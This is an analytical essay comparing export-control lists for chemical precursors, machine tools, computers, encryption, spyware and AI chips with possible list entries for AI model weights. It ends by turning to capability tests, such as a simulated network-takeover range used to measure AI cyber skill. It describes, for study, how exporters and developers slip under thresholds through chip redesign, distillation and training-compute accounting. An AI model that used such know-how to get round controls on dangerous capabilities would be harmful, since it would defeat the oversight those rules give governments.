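The treaty sets no minimum quantity for including exports in the national trade figures. In its guidance, the UK government tells organisations to declare if they exported any Schedule 2 chemical in the past year. The Belgian region of Wallonia, however, sets a minimum of 500 kilograms per product and country for Schedule 3 chemicals, according to Economie Wallonie's *Schedule 3 products*.

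Now suppose that the American company has potential customers for pure thiodiglycol in Germany, Brazil and Egypt. All three may want it for ink, but the rules treat them differently:

- Germany belongs to both the Convention and the Australia Group. The company can normally ship without an individual licence, and the sale goes into the annual figures.
- Brazil belongs to the Convention but not to the Australia Group. The treaty allows the sale, but the company needs a US licence. The Commerce Control List's *1C350 Chemicals that may be used as precursors for toxic chemical agents* applies chemical and biological controls to the whole entry, and these generally require a licence for countries outside the group.
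- Egypt has not joined the Convention, so the treaty bans the sale. An end-use certificate would not help, although it would for a Schedule 3 chemical such as triethanolamine, which manufacturers use in cosmetics.

The Egyptian customer could still buy an ink with 10 percent thiodiglycol. A bulk ink with 20 percent could not be sold to Egypt, even though it would not have to be declared, because the two rules have different limits. National law can add further duties. Singapore Customs (2025) lists storage and local sale among the activities with scheduled chemicals that may require a licence.

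Nothing in this process tells the company whether its Brazilian customer really makes ink. The licensing officer has to judge that.

### Chlorine

Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules, although German troops released it at Ypres in April 1915 in the first large gas attack of the First World War. Water companies use it as a disinfectant, and factories need it to make PVC. Heydenrych uses it as her example of an unlisted chemical that can serve as a weapon.

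Chlorine is not on Schedule 3, though it seems to fit the guidelines as well as phosgene does, since it has a history as a weapon and a large civilian market. It was probably left off more because of the size of that market than because of its toxicity. Listing it would have required many ordinary plants to file declarations, and inspectors would have learned very little about weapons from most of them.

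Using chlorine to harm people is still illegal, because the treaty's ban depends on purpose. But the treaty does not require annual declarations of chlorine stocks or end-use certificates for exports. Investigators may learn of misuse only after an attack. In 2023 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma five years earlier.

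Regulators face a similar choice with popular AI models. If an entry covers a model that millions of people use for office work, nearly all the resulting reports will concern harmless uses, but if it leaves the model out, no report will include the few harmful users.

### Identity, testing and quantity

Chemical lists depend on substances keeping their identity, so an old entry for thiodiglycol still describes thiodiglycol made in a new factory. Anyone who alters the molecule to escape the entry gets a different chemical, which may no longer work for the intended purpose. A slightly altered AI model, however, can still do almost everything it did before.

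A laboratory can also determine what a sample contains. One common method is mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. Analysts then compare the pattern with reference data from known chemicals. OPCW (2016) shows how specialists review such data before recommending it for the organisation's Central Analytical Database. Outside laboratories also analyse samples, and they must take part in proficiency tests to keep their OPCW designation (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025).

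An exporter and a customs officer who disagree about what a drum contains can settle the question by having a sample analyzed. If a competent laboratory finds no thiodiglycol in the sample, the drum contains at most a trace. A failed attempt to get a dangerous answer from an AI model is much weaker evidence that the model can't produce one, because it may have the capability without having shown it.

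The quantity of a chemical is a rough measure of the danger. A few grams of a precursor may be enough for research, while a military programme needs far more, so regulators can leave small users alone and concentrate on large ones. Inspectors can also compare the quantity a plant bought with the quantities it used and sold.

The trade figures are less reliable than this suggests. Heydenrych reports that about 70 percent of import and export data cannot be verified. Rautenbach and Kumar explain that some declarations fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, or confusion over units of weight. Still, an inspector can at least ask about a missing tonne of thiodiglycol.

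For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a chemical's tonnage is the computing power used to run it, rather than the number of copies, because computing power limits how much work the model can do. However, a small amount may be enough to get one dangerous answer.

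## Listing goods and software by technical parameters

Governments that want to control machine tools have to describe what the machines can do, because two tools from different makers may share no parts and still cut metal equally precisely. Most entries on the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list do this by specifying a kind of product, a measurable property of it, and a value beyond which the exporter needs a licence.

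### A machine-tool entry

A five-axis milling machine moves along three straight lines and around two axes of rotation at once, so it can carve curved shapes such as propeller blades. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, broke CoCom's rules by selling large milling machines to the Soviet Union. American officials believed the machines helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers.

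The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers certain machine tools in entry 2.B.1. The 2 is the category, materials processing, and the B is the group within it. Every category has the same five groups: A for systems and components; B for test, inspection and production equipment; C for materials; D for software; and E for technology.

The entry opens with a general description, which covers machine tools that cut metals, ceramics or composites and that, according to the maker's specification, "can be equipped" with electronic controls. A seller therefore can't avoid the entry by shipping the controller separately.

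Next come the parameters. For milling machines these are the number of axes that can move together and the "unidirectional positioning repeatability", which is how closely the machine returns to the same point when it approaches from the same direction each time. A smaller figure is better. A machine with five or more coordinated axes needs a licence if any one of its straight axes meets the value for its length:

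| Travel along the axis | Repeatability that brings the machine under control |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 metre | 0.9 micrometres or better |
| 1 metre to less than 4 metres | 1.4 micrometres or better |
| 4 metres or more | 6.0 micrometres or better |

A machine that can return to the same position to within 1.2 micrometres is on the list if one of its axes is 2 metres long, but not if all its axes are 80 centimetres long, because it is harder to stay precise over a longer distance.

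The list ties repeatability to an international standard, ISO 230-2:2014, so that buyers, makers and officials all measure it the same way. A maker can test every machine, or test five of a model and average the results for each axis. Suppose the five give 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 micrometres on a short axis. The average is 0.9, which meets the threshold, so the whole model needs a licence, including the two machines that would not have met it individually. If a model misses the threshold by no more than 0.7 micrometres, the list recommends that governments require the maker to reconfirm its accuracy every eighteen months. The list also requires testers to ignore measurement uncertainty.

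Several notes then narrow the entry by excluding, among other things, machines that can make only crankshafts, cutting tools, engraved jewellery parts or dental prostheses. Lathes for contact lenses are exempt if their controller accepts only ophthalmic software and they have no vacuum chuck, a device that holds the workpiece by suction. These exclusions are safe because each machine's design limits it to harmless work.

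Another note requires exporters to check a machine with several functions, such as turning and milling, against the entry for each function. A listed milling machine stays on the list even if a 3D printer is added to it.

The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) still had the same thresholds, exclusions and five-machine test in December 2025. According to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, a US government note, Wassenaar's members have also promised "extreme vigilance" in licensing items on the Very Sensitive List, which is stricter than the Sensitive List.

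### How software and technology depend on the machine

A buyer who cannot get the machine may try to get the knowledge to build one. The list therefore also covers software and technology, but most of these entries refer back to the machine instead of setting their own threshold. Entry 2.D.1 covers software "specially designed or modified" for developing or producing the equipment in groups A and B. It exempts ordinary programs that generate cutting instructions for particular parts.

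The Wassenaar list does not define "specially designed", so each state has to work out what it means. The United States adopted a two-step definition in 2013. The first step covers an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance, or if it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use with a listed item. The second step exempts items that the first would cover unintentionally, such as screws and bolts, or parts equivalent to those in an uncontrolled product already in production.

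For technology, the test is whether the information is "required", which the list defines as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels". Suppose an engineer emails a foreign colleague two files about a listed milling machine. One explains how to paint the housing, and the other how to correct for heat so that repeatability improves from 1.5 to 0.9 micrometres. Only the second is required technology, and it remains controlled even if the colleague plans to use it on an unlisted machine.

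This test can't be applied without a controlled level of performance, because it identifies the information responsible for reaching that level. It also assumes that an engineer can trace performance to particular pieces of know-how. That is reasonable to assume for a machine tool, but such tracing is much harder for an AI model.

Controls on information also have broad exemptions. Technology is exempt if it is basic scientific research, the minimum needed for a patent application, or "in the public domain", meaning that it has been made available with no restrictions on its further spread other than copyright. Software is exempt if it is in the public domain or mass-market. To count as mass-market, it must be sold from stock in shops without restriction, whether over the counter, by post, by telephone or online, and users must be able to install it without substantial help from the supplier.

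These exemptions reflect what a government can realistically stop, not how dangerous the information is. They also let a publisher end a control on information by publishing it. US rules restricted the export of PGP, an American encryption program, but not of printed books containing its source code, so in 1997 European volunteers assembled an international version by scanning the books.

### Computers

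A threshold separates dangerous items from harmless ones only while the parameter corresponds to the danger and civilian products stay below the threshold. Machine tools have met both conditions fairly well, since most factories don't need sub-micrometre precision. Governments had much more trouble setting thresholds for computers, because nearly every industry wanted them and they improved every year.

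In the 1990s the US government rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, explains that a higher rating generally meant more raw speed but did not show how a machine would perform on a given application. In January 1996 the government raised the threshold from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS, below which most exports needed no licence. It also divided countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Johnson (2000), testifying for GAO in the Senate, said that sales to military users in these countries needed a licence at a lower speed than sales to civilians.

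Ordinary computers soon passed these levels. A 1999 Apple television advertisement showed tanks surrounding the new Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under the controls. The president revised the controls four times between 1993 and February 2000 and again that August, when GAO recorded a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS for countries such as Russia and China. In January 2002 the threshold rose from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. It was then 95 times its January 1996 level, having doubled about every eleven months on average.

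Officials justified the 2002 increase by arguing that systems with up to 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available within months, IT World Canada reported. They concluded that other countries would sell such machines if American companies could not. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) acknowledges this focus on availability but calls for a more thorough analysis. A full justification would also have covered what a foreign military could do with a 190,000-MTOPS computer.

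Availability had not always been a strong argument against the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony on its September 1998 findings concluded that tier 3 countries could not freely get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules. American makers also reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in those countries. The controls may therefore still have limited what buyers there could get, even though the machines were becoming common in the United States.

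The international list moved more slowly. Wassenaar's members agreed in December 2002 to raise their own control level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, records in its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) that the United States wrote the change into its rules on 10 December 2003. That was almost two years after the president's announcement.

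The Wassenaar Arrangement's members later replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. Scientists simulating weapons or weather often need this precision, but AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is. The formula also does not add up the performance of computers connected by an ordinary network, so a buyer can link many machines that are each below the threshold.

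### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, a string of binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. Key length is therefore a fairly good measure of how hard a sound cipher is to break by trial and error, and it is easy to state.

In the early 1990s the US government classed most encryption as a munition but readily approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possible keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher broke the 40-bit encryption in eight days using ordinary workstations.

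At the end of 1996 the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would let officials recover the keys. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to build.

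Wassenaar's members agreed in December 1998 to remove export controls on encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, or up to 64 bits in mass-market products. In January 2000 the United States allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. Wassenaar's members dropped the 64-bit limit in December 2000.

The length of encryption keys corresponded to what governments feared, losing the ability to read foreign messages. The threshold failed because banks and online shops needed keys long enough to keep out criminals, and any such key also kept out intelligence agencies. Wassenaar's list still has a 56-bit threshold, but everyday products now use 128 or 256 bits, and a separate rule for mass-market encryption exempts most of them from control.

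### Intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members tried to control commercial spyware, which several companies had sold to governments that used it against dissidents. Hacking tools have no obvious equivalent of key length, so the members wrote an entry without a numerical threshold.

The Wassenaar Arrangement defines "intrusion software" by what it does. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it executes instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and copy-protection software, among other things.

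The members listed the systems for generating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself, since a victim might otherwise have needed a licence to take an infected laptop abroad. This choice caused most of the trouble. A security researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends it to the company that can fix it. Instructions for writing such a program looked very much like technology for developing intrusion software.

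BIS proposed a US version of the Wassenaar controls in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that supported attacks on previously unknown flaws. BIS received more than 260 comments, many from security companies that feared they would need a licence before warning a customer or colleague abroad about a flaw. BIS withdrew the proposal, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

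In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls. The UK government's list defines the first as finding, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, in order to get it fixed. The same exploit can therefore be exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker but controlled when the researcher sends it to a spyware company. Authorities keep the right to check that anyone claiming the exemption qualifies.

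The United States published its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. The rule included a new licence exception that lets companies send most of these items to most destinations. The exception is stricter for government customers in certain countries, and it does not apply when the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into a system without permission.

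The original entry failed for a different reason than the computer thresholds did. Attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so no description of the software's functions could distinguish attack from defence. The members had to add the recipient and the purpose to the entry. This makes the control more workable but much less like a list, because an official can no longer classify the item by examining it.

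### AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced ECCN 3A090, an entry for the chips that train and run AI models. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two thresholds. Its computing power had to be at least 4,800, in units that combined the chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so slow connections between them hinder training.

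The A100, a chip from the leading maker, Nvidia, reached both thresholds. Nvidia began selling Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later did the same with the newer and faster H100, selling the slowed version as the H800. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* notes that Intel also adapted a chip for China, and that the 2022 rule never limited the performance of individual processors.

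In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed and kept the threshold for computing power, now under the name total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula multiplies by 2 because makers usually count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The exporter calculates TPP for each bit length the chip supports and takes the highest result. The A100 can do 156 trillion of these multiply-add pairs per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. Multiplying by bit length keeps a maker from getting a low score just by designing for shorter numbers, and it avoids the zero that Wassenaar's formula gives some AI chips.

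BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (counting only the parts made with advanced manufacturing processes). According to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), the strictest part of the entry now covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The second test was meant to stop buyers from getting around the first by "purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" (BIS, quoted in Export Compliance Daily).

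Suppose a maker cut the A100 into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would have a third of the area, so the density would stay at about 6.0 and all three would still need a licence. If it were cut into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and would not need a licence, though the buyer would have to connect many more of them.

The table applies both rules to five Nvidia chips, using published specifications for speed and area. "Controlled" means the chip fell under the strictest part of the entry.

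| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB per second) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 | 8.7 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The A100 is only just above the thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Officials may well have picked a chip they wanted to restrict and then set the thresholds to cover it.

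Export controls on AI chips reached a consumer product in 2023, as earlier controls had with the Power Mac. DigiTimes listed the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, among the products affected. BIS had tried to spare consumer products with a third criterion, whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. CSET points out that the new rule still covered high-performing gaming chips. The exemption for chips not meant for data centres applies only below a TPP of 4,800, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Nvidia soon released the RTX 4090 D for China, with about 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of roughly 4,700.

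BIS also expected makers to design chips just below the main threshold, so it added a second band to the entry. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the band covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters could send some of these chips to China after notifying BIS and giving it a chance to object.

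Nvidia designed the H20 to miss both parts of the band. Its TPP is 32 points too low for the first, and its density is too low for the second. By TPP it has less than a sixth of the H800's computing power, but it can read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the original H100's 3.35. Generating an answer requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than computing power for running a model. TPP was a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training, but it understated what the H20 could do for a customer who already had a model.

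In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its connection speed or a combination of the two. BIS had removed connection speed from the entry's parameters eighteen months earlier.

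## Writing a list entry for an AI model

Control lists already cover some AI models, because they cover software and technology connected with listed goods. Before writing a new entry for AI, a government needs to know what the existing entries cover. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI found in 2026 that coverage depends mainly on two tests that also apply to machine tools: whether the software was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and whether the technology is "required" for that item's controlled performance.

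### What existing entries cover

An AI model could count as either software or technology. Wassenaar's definition of technology includes technical data, with "models" listed as an example alongside blueprints and formulae. The drafters probably meant engineering models, but Brockmann thinks the definition could conceivably also cover AI algorithms, training data and trained models.

Suppose an arms company sends three files to a partner abroad. The first is a learning algorithm, the second is a set of thermal images in which staff have labelled every armoured vehicle, and the third is the finished model, which steers a listed missile towards such vehicles.

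The algorithm is probably not controlled. Developers share basic algorithms openly and use them for many purposes, so Brockmann expects that most would fail the "required" test even if the finished model were controlled. The images are harder to classify. Raw pictures enable very little, but people who select and label them for a purpose build some of that purpose into the data. Brockmann notes that many arms producers prepare or commission their own training data, which makes its link to a weapon easier to show. The finished model is the easiest to classify, since the company made it for the missile.

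A general-purpose model usually fails both tests. Its developer didn't design it for any listed item. It may help engineers with thousands of listed items by writing code or explaining a paper without being "peculiarly responsible" for the performance of any of them. Brockmann accepts that off-the-shelf models can end up in sensitive military systems, but he thinks controlling every transfer of widely useful models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. If the developer has published the weights, the public-domain exemption generally applies anyway.

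Further training can change the result, because the software test includes the words "or modified". If the arms company trains a general-purpose model on its missile data, the new version may need a licence even though it got nearly all its abilities from an uncontrolled one. Some training methods store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, which works only with the original model. An official could permit or refuse an adapter made for missile guidance by itself. However, this works only for capabilities that somebody added on purpose, and most of the worrying capabilities of general-purpose models come from their ordinary training.

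States also interpret the two tests differently, and Brockmann recommends that they publish their interpretations. He suggests adding entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with parameters that would help exporters classify data and models. The United States and China had each written a narrow entry of roughly this kind in 2020.

### Two narrow entries

In January 2020 the United States began to control software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images, under ECCN 0D521. The entry covered a program only if it let the user pick out examples of an object through a graphical interface, evened out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the examples, trained the network on them, and then used the network to find the object in other images. Exports to every country except Canada needed a licence.

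An engineer could check a program against this description in an afternoon. The description would also have been easy to avoid, because it did not cover a program that took typed commands and had no graphical interface. It also covered only one method, in which the user first collects examples of the object. Newer image models can often find an object from a written description alone.

The entry was temporary from the start. BIS uses the 0D521 number for software that it wants to control before it has chosen a permanent entry for it, and the listing expires after a year unless BIS renews it or moves the item to another entry. BIS renewed this one in January 2021. Without a special finding by a senior official, BIS can keep an item under this number for no more than three years in total, and for that long only if the government has proposed a matching control to an international regime.

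China's entry is much broader. In August 2020 its government added "personalised information push services based on data analysis" to its catalogue of technologies that need an export licence. The phrase describes the algorithm that chooses videos for each TikTok user, and the government added it while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. The entry has no technical threshold, and read literally it also covers software that an online shop uses to recommend products based on a customer's past purchases.

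Wording this vague would fail Wassenaar's criterion of a clear and objective specification. It was adequate for the Chinese government because officials wanted a say over one sale and could ignore the other cases it covered. Exporters of less prominent products would struggle to tell whether the control applied to them.

Both entries describe a single function. A general-purpose model has no single function, so the American officials who wrote an entry for such models in 2025 described them by the amount of computing used to train them.

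### The entry for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the "parameters" of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, meaning every value the model learns in training, including its weights. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same threshold. Reaching it would take roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips a little over three months, assuming the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed.

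The total included fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, but not the work of collecting and curating the training data.

A holder could escape a list of checksums by altering a few weights, but not this entry, because the altered file still comes from the same training. The disadvantage is that nobody can classify a model by examining its file. The file shows how many weights the model has but not how long the developer trained it, so an official would also need the developer's records.

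Two notes narrowed the entry. The first excluded published weights. It also let people train published models further without bringing them under control, up to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. BIS explained that the benefits of open models currently outweighed their risks, since small companies use them for work such as translation and independent researchers use them to study safety.

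The second note defined the reference figure as the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The control did not apply to closed models trained with fewer operations. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was available for download. The AI Safety Institute, then the government's centre for testing models, and the Department of Energy were to judge which models qualified. Developers could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to do it.

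The second note improved on the old computer controls, whose threshold rose only when a president raised it. The threshold in 4E091 was meant to rise automatically whenever someone published a better model, so the entry would have included its own foreign availability test.

The wording of the second note may have defeated this purpose. BIS said the note would free closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, but the comparison was based on numbers of operations, and an efficient developer can make a strong model with few of them. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 needed only about 6 percent of the 10^26 threshold. If a developer can match the best published model with that few operations, the reference figure is far below the threshold and the second note frees no additional models. A closed model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations would stay under control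 even if it scored worse than Kimi K2.5 on every benchmark. Officials could have avoided this by comparing benchmark scores directly.

Comparing scores would also have had a weakness, because general benchmarks average many skills. A closed model could score below the best open model overall and still be better at breaking into computers, the kind of capability the control was meant to cover.

### Who needed a licence

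The rule required a licence for every destination in the world, but made an exception for companies based in 18 foreign countries and territories it named as low-risk, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Developers could send controlled weights to these companies without applying for a licence, as long as the company's ultimate parent also had its headquarters in one of the 18 or in the United States. BIS would review licence applications for other destinations under a presumption of denial.

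The rule also covered some weights that had never been in the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods made abroad with American technology, the entry applied to models trained on advanced chips under US export controls. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model in Brazil on such chips would have needed the US government's permission to send the weights to a customer in Portugal.

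Now suppose that an American developer trains a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. Each weight takes part in about two operations for every token when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the computers work out how to correct it. The usual estimate of training compute is therefore:

6 × weights × tokens = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

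At this stage the model is 10 percent below the threshold, so the list alone does not stop the developer from sending it to anyone. The developer then trains the model to reason and follow instructions, which takes another 1.5 × 10^25 operations. This brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, so the entry covers the model unless the second note exempts it.

The result depends on what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Suppose that writing and grading the answers took two thirds of the 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If that work counts as training, the model is over the threshold. The developer's lawyers would have a strong reason to argue that it is the collection of training data. In that case only the other 5 × 10^24 operations are included, and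 the total is 9.5 × 10^25, which is under the threshold.

If the entry does cover the model, its treatment depends on what the developer does with it:

| What the developer does | Under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Copies the weights to its own data centre in Singapore | No individual licence, because the company is American |
| Sells a copy to a German carmaker in Germany | No individual licence |
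| Sells a copy to a Singaporean bank in Singapore | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |
| Lets the same bank use the model online | No new restriction |
| Lets a Chinese engineer on its staff in California work with the weights | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | No licence |

The engineer's case is a deemed export, because American law normally treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempted employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 low-risk places. Without this exemption, many American laboratories would have needed licences for their own foreign researchers.

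The last row is hard to reconcile with the third. A developer could not count on permission to sell a copy of its weights to a bank in Singapore, but it could publish the same weights for anyone to download, including the bank. BIS had practical reasons for allowing this and promised to keep monitoring the risks of open models. But the control worked only as long as developers had commercial reasons to keep their best weights secret.

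### Training compute as a measure of danger

Training compute was once a fair guide to what a model could do, but it never measured danger directly. A model trained on a great deal of virology is more worrying than an equally large one trained on chess games, even though both took the same number of operations to train. The 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, partly accounted for this by setting its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

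Training methods also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate held, performance that took 10^26 operations to reach in January 2025 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. Models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold can therefore become more capable each year, even if nobody tries to avoid the threshold.

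A developer who wanted to avoid the control could use distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. For example, the developer could train a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and, without exporting it, use its answers to train a small model with 2 × 10^25. The small model may gain much of the large one's skill at a particular task. Entry 4E091 did not count the collection of training data toward a model's training total, so the small model would probably have been free to export.

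Run-time computing further weakens training compute as a measure, because a customer with more chips can get better performance from the same weights without changing the training total.

A more capable model can take less compute to train than a weaker one. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a generally weaker model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by adding reasoning training to a smaller model than by scaling up the first stage of training again. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought that GPT-6 would probably take more compute. If its estimate for GPT-5 is right, 4E091 would have covered GPT-4.5, whose estimated training compute is above the entry's threshold, but not the stronger GPT-5.

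### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds know most of this. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and basing the more burdensome decisions on tests of the models themselves. The main advantage of compute is that it can be calculated before a model exists. A developer has to reserve tens of thousands of chips before a large training run, so it can work out the total in advance, and a regulator can ask about the model before it is built. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model to test, and eliciting its full abilities is slow. Compute also costs much less to check, and using it as a first filter spares small developers from having to prove that their models are harmless.

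The EU's AI Act uses compute in this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may also argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose the risks the law targets, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic data towards the total, which makes distillation a less attractive way to stay under the threshold.

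The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as benchmark performance and number of users. This power is likely to matter because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is above the European threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, though their capability scores are nearly equal. The Act handles both kinds of error by letting officials decide case by case, but this means a developer below the threshold can't be certain that it will stay outside the rules.

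A mistake also does less harm under the European law. If the presumption covers a harmless model, the developer has to run tests and write reports that may be unnecessary. Under the American rule, the developer could have lost most of its foreign customers for the weights, while a model just below the compute threshold could have gone to almost any buyer without further review. Compute seems to me a defensible reason to examine a model, but too weak on its own to justify refusing its export.

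### Rescission

The entry was never tested in practice. BIS put the rule into effect on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports the administration's view that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule while they waited for its formal rescission.

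For eighteen months, 4E091 was still in the published regulations, and exporters had only the announcement to rely on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether parts of the rule that had restated earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations behind the AI Diffusion Rule and confirmed that BIS had never enforced them. BIS kept one of the licence exceptions and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, but it removed the entry for model weights, as both Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirm. Holland & Knight add that BIS also removed the foreign direct product rule for weights and the licence exception for the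 low-risk countries.

The rescission is weak evidence against list entries for weights, because much of the opposition concerned the rule's larger part, which set a worldwide licence requirement for chips and sorted countries into three tiers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) cautions that the end of this framework does not broadly lift American controls, and the new rule tightens those on chips, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. American exporters of weights must again ask whether the model was specially designed for a listed item, or whether the buyer plans a prohibited use.

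## Testing whether a model has a listed capability

A list entry could name the dangerous capability itself instead of a training-compute figure. OpenAI already classifies its own models by capability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity under this policy if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

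Nobody could classify a model from this description alone, because it gives no number for "many", no measure of a good defence, and no standard for how hard a tester has to try.

### From a description to a test

Wassenaar's machine-tool entry relies on an international measuring standard. An entry for an AI capability would need a test, a passing score and a limit on the effort allowed. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test that could serve. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

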